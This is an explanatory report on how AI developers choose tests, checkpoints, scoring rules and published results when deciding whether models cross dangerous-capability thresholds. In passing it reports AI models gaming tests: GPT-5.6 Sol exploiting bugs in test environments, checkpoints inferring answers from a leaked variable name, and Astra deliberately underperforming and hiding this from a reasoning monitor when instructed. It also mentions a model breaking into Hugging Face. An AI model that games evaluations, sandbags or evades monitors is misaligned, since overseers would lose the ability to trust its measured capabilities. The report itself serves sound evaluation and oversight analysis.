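# Selective reporting, checkpoint choice and task selection in AI developers' capability-threshold disclosures

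## What a threshold disclosure is and which choices the developer makes

Before releasing a new model, the largest AI developers test whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example by guiding them in making a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards each one calls for. The developer describes each threshold in words, as something a person could do with the model's help or something the model could do alone. The developer also publishes a system card with the model, which reports on its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover several models at once. A threshold disclosure is the part of a system card or risk report where the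 developer says which thresholds a model has or has not reached, and why.

The first frameworks were voluntary but later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Developers still make most of the judgments themselves, since they write the frameworks, run most of the tests, interpret the results and pay for the safeguards. At OpenAI, for example, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

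### Thresholds and what they trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis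 cycle on connected equipment without human intervention.

The two levels require safeguards at different stages. At High, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before it releases the model, and suitable security around the model during development. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it has committed to halt further development until it has specified what would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still applied these definitions to its GPT-6 Astra model the following month.

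One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and could take such a weapon from design to deployment. When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic extends the protections it already applies against known weapons to a wider set of uses. These protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), vetted access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

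These protections add expense and delay. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% and reported a pause of about two weeks in some training. Not all of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was reacting both to Astra's test results and to an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI tied delays in Astra's development and release directly to the Critical cybersecurity rating and warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic has had the same problem with legitimate biology requests. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about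 85% to reduce false alarms.

### From a test to a published verdict

Seven steps separate the wording of a threshold from the verdict on a model, and the developer has some freedom at each one. A single test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how they work.

The developer first chooses which tests to run. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give the model to novices and see whether they build a weapon, so OpenAI has to guess what stops a novice today. It hypothesizes that laboratory skill, especially skill learned by doing, is one of the main obstacles, and it runs four tests of that skill. One consists of 322 questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The developer is free to decide which obstacle matters, which tests serve as proxies for it and when to drop a test. Anthropic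 writes in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

Next the developer picks a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Checkpoints of the same model can differ in ability and in how readily they refuse requests. Developers also train helpful-only models, which do not refuse, to test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. On the virology questions, OpenAI tested a version of Astra that still refuses some requests. It also reported results for a helpful-only version on most of its current tests for the Critical biology threshold.

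The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers choose the prompt, the tools, any extra training, the computing time and the harness, which is the software that surrounds the model during a test and sets how many attempts it gets. OpenAI has committed to use the highest-capability settings and the best harnesses available at the time, to approximate what a determined attacker would achieve. The testers decide how much effort is enough.

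Scoring also involves choices. Each virology question lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. A rule that gave partial credit would produce a different score. The developer must also decide how to score refusals. OpenAI counts each one as a correct answer, reasoning that the model might have known the answer if its refusals had been removed. This raised Astra's score on this test from 55.78% to a refusal-adjusted 63.11%.

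The developer compares the score with an indicative threshold, a result on one test that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI set the indicative threshold for the virology questions at 31%. SecureBio had tested 36 virologists, whose average score was 22.1% and whose 78th percentile was 30.8%, and OpenAI rounded the 30.8% to estimate the 80th percentile. Astra scores above 31% under either scoring rule. But nothing in the framework's description of a dangerous novice supports using the 80th percentile of experts as the comparison, so that choice is a judgment. The wording of the capability threshold is also a judgment. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated definitions of two thresholds since the previous report, including the one for novel weapons.

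OpenAI leaves the verdict to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than to test scores alone, and its Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper studies before deciding. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four laboratory tests. OpenAI suspected that two of those three were saturated, meaning that models now score too high on them for the results to distinguish one model from another. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, but said that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

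Last, the developer decides how much to publish. Some omissions protect the public. OpenAI, for example, withheld the names of the products in which Astra had found unpatched security flaws. Anthropic redacts its risk reports to protect details of its training methods and the organisations it works with. The developer also decides which results to print, how fully to describe a test and whether to mention runs left out of the card.

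### Why a developer may want a low score

Companies have long picked flattering benchmarks for product launches because higher scores help sell the product. In a threshold disclosure, a developer can benefit from a low score. If the score keeps a model below the threshold, the developer avoids delay, a larger computing bill and complaints from blocked customers. Both incentives can apply to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls the two, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Anthropic also concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model can excel at programming without being able to replace a leading weapons scientist. But the incentives behind them differ, and a reader used to looking for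 inflated benchmark scores may miss understated ones in a disclosure.

Developers also have reasons to report that a model has crossed a threshold. Saying that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises a skill that customers pay for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was courting customers for defensive cybersecurity and saw those sales as a critical revenue stream, in the same article that described the limits on Astra's release. Reporting a crossing can also make a company look careful, and a developer that wrongly rules a model safe has far more to explain than one that was too cautious. A high rating causes little disruption if the safeguards are already built, but it can delay a launch if they aren't. The balance of these motives probably varies with the capability area and the timing, so nobody can infer from incentives alone which way a particular disclosure is biased.

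### Selection, haste and justified change

The same gap in a system card can arise in three quite different ways, though critics often treat it as evidence of bad faith.

Deliberate selection means the developer sees the results and then keeps the test, checkpoint or scoring rule that gives the verdict it wants. To prove this, a critic would need to know what the developer knew and when, and system cards rarely include that information.

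Rushed testing makes results selective even when nobody intends it. In the 2024 review of its own compliance, which it keeps on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of having substantially underestimated the models to be low. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had limited time when it tested how easily overseers can monitor Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the part of its work in which the model acts as an agent. Leaving out a technique usually lowers the measured ability, so rushed testing tends towards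 the verdict that burdens the developer least.

Sometimes the developer changes the method because the old one was flawed. OpenAI used to give its models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one would. From the transcripts, it learned that some interim checkpoints had inferred this from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, explained the flaw and reported Astra's result a final time, a score of 0.0% against an old indicative threshold of 30%. A developer trying to keep a model below the threshold would have had a reason to keep a test that produced such a low score. OpenAI also wrote that it had begun working on replacements before it started testing Astra, although outsiders can't verify the timing.

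That case suggests three questions to ask about any change: whether the developer decided on it before seeing the results, whether it also reported the result under the old method, and which way the change moved the verdict. The answers show how far readers can rely on the result, though they won't reveal anyone's motives.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A rule-in is the conclusion that a model has reached a threshold, and a rule-out is the conclusion that it has not. The two need different kinds of evidence. Suppose that a score of $T$ on some task would count as dangerous, and write $s(e)$ for the model's score under a method of elicitation $e$, which covers the prompt, the tools, the harness and the computing budget. For safety, the quantity that matters is the best score anyone could get:

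$$C = \max_{e} s(e)$$

Testers try only some methods. If one of them gives $s(e) \geq T$, then $C \geq T$, at least for that task. If all of them fall short, $C$ may still be above $T$, because someone else may later find a better method. A test score is only a lower bound on capability, so it can't provide the upper bound that a rule-out needs.

A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new harness, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have wrongly concluded from the first result that the model was below it.

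A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is no evidence that it underperformed in the real tests, but it does mean that OpenAI could not count on noticing if it had.

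Barnett and Thiergart argue that more testing of the current kind cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but they allow a partial exception when the concern is misuse by people. In that case, testers only need to find better methods of drawing out those capabilities than attackers do. Developers have advantages here, such as helpful-only models and the ability to train the model further, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current evaluations meet this standard. The exception doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, because the model may use abilities that no tester found.

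OpenAI calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet its framework lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model lacks High or Critical capability when its scores stay below the indicative thresholds. These positions are consistent only if each indicative threshold is far enough below the dangerous level that the model would still fall short of that level with better elicitation. A rule-out therefore depends mostly on the size of that margin. Counting refusals as correct answers does not provide the margin, because it corrects for the model's unwillingness to answer but not for weak prompts or poor tools.

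Both companies have run into this limit. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It slowed development for that reason, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the threshold. The timing of safeguards matters for selective reporting because weak testing saves the developer money if safeguards wait for a finding that the model has reached the threshold. If safeguards instead start as soon as the developer cannot rule the threshold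 out, weak testing should leave it unable to do so, provided that whoever judges the evidence can see how weak it was.

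## Choosing the tests: suites, subsets, retirements and replacements

Each test represents one of the obstacles, or bottlenecks, that a model would have to help a person overcome. The task has to be safe but require a similar skill. At the Critical level in biology, one bottleneck is designing a new pathogen. As a safe substitute, OpenAI gives the model laboratory measurements for about half of a set of small changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and asks it to predict the measurements for the rest.

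A task like this is better at ruling a threshold out than at ruling it in. OpenAI argues that predicting SHP2 is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly at it may well lack the harder skill too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models contains a similar argument about a set of small research tasks: a model that couldn't do most of them would not meet the company's expectations of an entry-level researcher. If $D$ stands for the dangerous ability and $P$ for passing the test, the argument is

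$$D \Rightarrow P, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \neg P \Rightarrow \neg D$$

A pass proves much less than a failure, because harmless models may have the skill as well.

Every dangerous model would pass a good rule-out test. But models will usually start passing it before they become dangerous, and from then on it can't rule anything out. The developer then needs a harder test, but if that test is harder than the dangerous task itself, a dangerous model could fail it, so a low score wouldn't rule out danger. Replacing tests is therefore a normal part of the method, and developers can misjudge the difficulty each time.

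### Which tests count towards the verdict

A workshop of 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI identify five bottlenecks to watch at the Critical level in biology: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four of OpenAI's current Critical-level tests measure novel design. Testing one bottleneck can be enough to rule out Critical capability, since a model that lacks an indispensable skill can't reach that level whatever else it can do. But a model can also reach the Critical level by completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, which may depend more on laboratory automation than on design.

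SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, also ran its own broader tests. In one, a model must rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. Two versions of Astra were also the first models SecureBio had tested that generated designable proteins within SecureBio's limits on time and computing. OpenAI reported these results but gave no indicative threshold, so readers can't tell what score would have counted against the verdict.

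In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer of 2026, OpenAI sorted its own cybersecurity tests into those for the High threshold, one for the Critical threshold and three "informational" tests with no threshold. So a developer can publish a test score without giving it any formal part in the threshold decision.

### Using part of a public benchmark

Developers also choose which questions to use from a benchmark. Two well-documented examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 real software bugs. The model reads a bug report and the surrounding code, then writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. When OpenAI released the set in 2024, it classed 45 of the bugs as taking more than an hour to fix.

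In May 2025 Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 42 of these long tasks, the ones it considered valid. The tasks were a proxy for an early-warning threshold, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic set the bar at completing more than half the tasks, or more than 21, on average over ten runs. Opus 4 averaged 16.6 and Sonnet 4 averaged 15.4, both below the bar.

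Picking the hard tasks made sense for a threshold about long work, because most tasks in the full set are shorter fixes. But faulty tasks can easily distort the score on such a small set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Software engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes, and others checked for features that the bug report never mentioned. One required a specific function name that appeared nowhere in the report.

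The audit doesn't show how many of Anthropic's 42 tasks had such faults, but nine impossible ones would have been enough to change the result for Opus 4, because its score of 16.6 is just over half of the remaining 33. For Sonnet 4, it would have taken twelve. A changed result would have mattered more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic aimed to have a stricter security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached this threshold. It released Opus 4 under that standard anyway because of biological risks, but released Sonnet 4 under the lower one.

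Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page explaining how the research group runs the benchmark, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because their tests need network access, and describes such exclusions as fairly common.

A reader can work out how much an omission like this could matter. If a model scores $s$ on $n$ tasks out of $N$, its score on the full set must lie between two extremes, one where it fails every omitted task and one where it passes them all:

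$$\frac{sn}{N} \;\leq\; s_{\text{full}} \;\leq\; \frac{sn + (N - n)}{N}$$

A score of 75% on 477 tasks corresponds to between about 72% and 76% on all 500. A difference of a few points can change which company leads a product comparison, but it rarely affects whether a model has passed a threshold far from its score.

Neither subset is still in use. Epoch AI reports that, for later releases, Anthropic fixed the problems and used all 500 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and now uses a suite of five research and engineering tests for its AI self-improvement threshold. By that February, Anthropic was relying on more subjective assessments to rule out one of its thresholds for automated research.

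### When a test stops working

Besides faulty questions, OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified cited contamination, meaning that models had seen the questions or answers in training. OpenAI prompted GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to recall tasks, and all three reproduced details of the original fixes. Score increases caused by contamination reflect how much of the benchmark a model has seen.

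OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, an 80.3% pass rate implies that models pass some of the broken ones. OpenAI found some tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix and others so strict that they reject a good one. Overly strict tests are the greater danger when a developer is trying to rule out a capability, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

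The most common reason for dropping a test is saturation, but developers use the word for several different situations. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string, so that test had almost no room left to separate better models. But OpenAI suggested that TroubleshootingBench, one of its four tests of laboratory skill, might be saturated when Sol scored only 48.0%, slightly less than the model before it. A plateau that far below 100% could mean that the remaining questions are faulty or that models have stopped improving at something difficult, and only an audit of the questions can show which.

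In 2025 Anthropic used "saturated" in yet another sense. Its second test for the early-warning threshold asked the model to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had set the bar at success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out. The test could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, but a test that a model fails two-thirds of the time can still separate better models from worse ones. Anthropic reported all of this openly, but by calling the test saturated, it treated a warning sign as a reason to set the test aside.

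Something similar could happen to OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in biology, because OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed. If it retires them without replacing them, Astra's results will change from three passes out of four to one out of two, although the model will be no less capable.

Still, developers can't simply keep their old tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work alone, has had the same trouble with its own suite. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated.

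METR (2026) could not get a robust measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it had to rely on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. An outside verdict reached this way depends partly on which evidence the developer chooses to share.

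By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR also asked models to design new tests, but its staff found none of the tests useful, so people still have to write the replacements.

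### The tests OpenAI dropped

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* shows how much of a suite can change in a short time. OpenAI had used three biology tests for the Critical threshold. It retired two of them and added three that use unpublished laboratory data: the SHP2 test, a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, and a test of how bacteria-infecting viruses evolve alongside small loops of DNA.

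One of the retired tests is the protein-binding test in which a variable name containing "single_true" revealed that only one of the five candidates would bind. OpenAI had reported Sol's result on this test as the share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts. A model that used the leak and guessed at random would solve $1 - (4/5)^4$, or 59%, of the problems, almost twice the 30% bar. Such a leak could cause a false alarm by raising scores, but it can't explain Astra's score of 0.0%. That score is below what blind guessing would achieve, so it is probably due in part to the format, which also required the model to work out how many candidates would bind. Renaming the variable would have fixed the leak, but the test would still have been weak evidence for a rule-out.

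In the other retired test, the model had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins. Another AI model, BPNet, predicted how well the designs would bind, and no laboratory checked them. OpenAI worried that a better score might come to mean that a model was copying BPNet's mistakes. This is a sound reason to prefer measured results, regardless of Astra's score.

OpenAI dropped three cybersecurity tests. It described two of them, the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, which covers flaws in web applications, as saturated. It had already replaced the capture-the-flag challenges once, choosing 63 that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. Selecting questions because one model fails them makes that model look weak and can exaggerate the next model's progress. OpenAI had run only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because of technical problems.

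The third, VulnLMP, had been OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test. It gave the model the source code of widely used software and days to look for flaws. Sol found promising flaws but never built a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence against a Critical rating. For Astra, OpenAI replaced VulnLMP with a group of automated tests and trials supervised by its own security experts, who were not allowed to guide the model. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release.

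OpenAI had changed its self-improvement suite one model earlier, with Sol. It dropped Monorepo-Bench, in which models make requested changes to code, because the test was becoming saturated, and OPQA, another internal test, because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. Tests in this area have changed especially fast. OpenAI's December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 listed four self-improvement tests. By the following summer, OpenAI had dropped all but MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and had replaced many of that test's problems.

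### Swapping tests after seeing the results

All these reasons are plausible, but a developer could give the same reasons for dropping a test that produced an inconvenient result. Some simple arithmetic shows why the timing matters. Suppose a model really is dangerous and has an 80% chance of passing any suitable test. A developer who commits to one test in advance has a 20% chance of wrongly ruling the danger out. A developer who runs ten such tests, and publishes one that the model failed, can do so with probability

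$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Real tests overlap in what they measure, so the true effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. A team that retires every test its models pass and keeps those they fail will produce the same bias without any dishonesty, even if it gives a respectable technical reason each time.

The verdicts on Astra suggest that test selection is a greater concern in biology and self-improvement than in cybersecurity. OpenAI already had cybersecurity results when it published the new list of tests, because it had based its August warning about the Critical level on them. But it then gave Astra the most severe rating available, so any selection did not help it avoid safeguards. In biology and self-improvement, the changes accompany decisions in which OpenAI ruled out Astra reaching a threshold, and there selection could have helped the company.

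### Reporting old and new tests side by side

There is a cheap safeguard against a biased replacement, which is to publish results on both the old tests and the new ones for one release. Running the new model on the old tests shows whether the old suite would have given a different verdict. Running the previous model on the new tests shows whether the replacement is harder. Let $m$ be the distance between a score and its bar, on some common scale. The change from one disclosure to the next then splits into two parts:

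$$m_{\text{new test}}^{\text{new model}} - m_{\text{old test}}^{\text{old model}} = \left(m_{\text{new test}}^{\text{new model}} - m_{\text{new test}}^{\text{old model}}\right) + \left(m_{\text{new test}}^{\text{old model}} - m_{\text{old test}}^{\text{old model}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the change in the model and the second is the effect of changing the test. A reader can't separate them without the previous model's result on the new test.

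OpenAI met this standard in biology, partly met it in cybersecurity and did not meet it in self-improvement.

| Area | Dropped tests | Astra's scores on the dropped tests | Sol's published scores | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (Critical level) | Protein binding, DNA design | 0.0% and 11.27% | Old and new tests | Below Critical |
| Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench, VulnLMP | None | Old tests and the new automated ones | Critical |
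| AI self-improvement | OPQA, Monorepo-Bench | None | New tests only | Below High |

In biology, the change of tests did not create the rule-out, because Astra fell below the bar on the retired tests as well as the new ones. It also came closer to the bar on the new tests. On the retired tests, Sol had reached about a quarter of the bar for protein binding and 15% of the bar for DNA design, and Astra did worse on both. On the new SHP2 test, Sol reached half of the bar and Astra two-thirds. On the new coronavirus test, Sol reached 57% and Astra 60%. These percentages don't measure ability on a common scale, and how OpenAI set the new bars is a separate question.

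The missing cyber results matter less, partly because of the verdict and partly because readers can compare Sol's results on the old tests with its results on the new automated ones. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had called informational when it tested Sol, became part of the main suite for Astra. When it released Astra, OpenAI also published Sol's results on the other new automated tests. Sol solved 68.7% of the reverse-engineering challenges in SRE-Bench, for example, against Astra's 99.2%. Some of the replacements are already becoming less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from training. OpenAI therefore built another version using only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

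The record is weakest for self-improvement. Neither the self-improvement section of the Sol card nor the corresponding section on Astra contains scores on the tests that OpenAI was dropping. Cost probably doesn't explain the missing Monorepo-Bench score, because OpenAI ran Astra on that test in the experiment where it told the model to underperform. Astra would probably have scored high, since OpenAI already considered the test close to saturation, but a high score alone wouldn't have shown that Astra had reached the High threshold. OpenAI could have given readers more information by reporting results on the solvable OPQA problems. Without these scores, nobody outside the company can check whether the old suite would have supported the same rule-out.

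The same check is useful when a test changes but keeps its name. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, has a set of hacking challenges called FrontierCyber. Sol's system card lists it as solving 19 of 197 challenges (10%). Astra's system card lists Sol as solving 34 of 226 (15%) and Astra as solving 86 of 226 (38%). On the same 226 challenges, Astra solved about 2.5 times as many as Sol, but comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's older 10% would make the gain look almost fourfold.

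OpenAI's one remaining Critical-level biology test, which asks models to predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package, also differs between the cards. When OpenAI tested Sol, it described a computer with a graphics processor and 1,000 sequences to predict, but for Astra it described one with an ordinary processor and 1,100 sequences. Sol's score is 0.529 in both cards, which suggests that OpenAI copied the old figure instead of running Sol again. If the processor really changed, comparing that score with Astra's 0.528 could understate the newer model's ability.

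The virology test shrank from 350 questions to 322 between the same two cards, while the bar stayed at 31%. This omission can't have affected the verdict, because Astra would still have scored 51%, before any adjustment for refusals, if it had failed all 28 missing questions.

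## Choosing the checkpoint: which version of the model was tested before release

A language model keeps changing until its release. The developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions, use tools, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests, saving checkpoints along the way. Some safety tests take weeks, especially those with outside experts or human volunteers, so the developer often has a newer version by the time the results arrive. It must then either repeat the test on the version it plans to release or argue that the old result still applies.

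An early snapshot shows how fast an ability is growing while there is still time to build safeguards, but it lacks whatever later training will add. A near-final version has the same base model as the release and most of the same post-training, so its scores are usually close to the release's, though a late fix to something like tool use can raise the release's scores sharply. The release version shows what customers will get, but its refusals can hide its capabilities. A helpful-only model mostly avoids this problem, but it is trained separately, so it can be better or worse at technical work than the released model.

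Later training usually makes a model more capable, or makes its abilities easier to draw out, so a low score on a capability test from an earlier checkpoint tends to understate the danger. But behaviour, such as a willingness to deceive, can change in either direction after a little extra training, so an earlier result may be too alarming or too reassuring.

### The o1 system card

On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, as the successor to o1-preview. OpenAI's framework at the time rated models from Low to Critical in four areas, and the company could deploy a model only if it rated no higher than Medium with safeguards in place. OpenAI (2024) rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, the same ratings as o1-preview.

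Readers noticed that o1 had sometimes scored lower than its predecessor, o1-preview. On capture-the-flag hacking challenges, o1 solved 46% at high-school level, 13% at college level and 13% at professional level, while o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. The industry analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. According to Roon, the risk tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and the released model was better than o1-preview in every way that mattered. Roon was not sure why the company hadn't explained this better.

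The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in a long critical review, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (Mowshowitz, 2024). Another reader had asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. But an old checkpoint is a bigger problem for that purpose than for a product comparison, where a low score makes the company look somewhat less impressive. When the aim is to rule out danger, a low score supports the conclusion that the model is safe, even though the released version might have scored higher.

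Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published results for a weaker model under the name of the one it was releasing. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. He also suggested that OpenAI had never warned readers that the results were out of date. That was not quite right, because OpenAI cautioned near the start of the edition dated 5 December that exact figures for the production model might vary slightly. In a single sentence on page 15, it also described the model it called o1 in the risk tests as "near-final". That edition predates OpenAI's corrections, so the sentence was probably there from the first day. But it was easy to miss and did not indicate that the release version was noticeably better.

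On 19 December OpenAI (2024) added a section that named two checkpoints and matched them to the tests. It had run the tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, reasoning and languages other than English on the release version. The risk tests under its framework and the work of outside testers had used the near-final one. (OpenAI had already launched an improved o1 two days before, which the card did not cover.)

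Without OpenAI's list, even a careful reader could misjudge which version was tested. Mowshowitz saw that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, had become more effective against o1 on one test, and he hoped that the released model had reversed this. The list shows that the result came from the released model. He also assumed that METR had tested the final o1, although OpenAI had written in the card that METR used an earlier checkpoint.

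### Were the changes to o1 really small?

In the added section, OpenAI argued that the old risk results still applied because the base model was the same and later work had only brought "incremental post-training improvements", such as following instructions and formats better. This argument is reasonable when applied to tests of knowledge, since a model is unlikely to learn much virology from a few weeks of training on how to format its answers.

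It is much weaker for the hacking tests. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI said that o1 had done worse than o1-preview on the hacking challenges largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. OpenAI had since improved the model's instruction following, but it carried the low scores over to the improved model.

METR's results support the same conclusion. With a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the harness, partly by having o1 choose between six options at each step, o1 performed comparably to people with two hours per task. METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Better instruction-following could plausibly have prevented some of those failures.

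The Low rating for cybersecurity may still have been right. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low, so the release version of o1 could have matched it and still been rated Low. A Medium rating would also have allowed the release. Mowshowitz wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if o1 belonged at Medium in more areas, but would be surprised if it belonged at High. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a company to rate a High model as Medium. OpenAI could have settled the question by rerunning the hacking challenges on the release version, since they don't need human participants or expert graders.

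### Less time for testing

Lack of time is a likely reason for relying on older checkpoints. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers (JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

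The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on checkpoints that it later updated. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models, and that automation had made its testing faster.

Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse, but not a trial in which volunteers spend two days drafting a plan and experts grade the results. Roon had said four months earlier that the released o1 was clearly better than the version used in the risk tests. A company can also check whether the tested and released versions are "essentially the same" by running part of a test on both and publishing the two scores.

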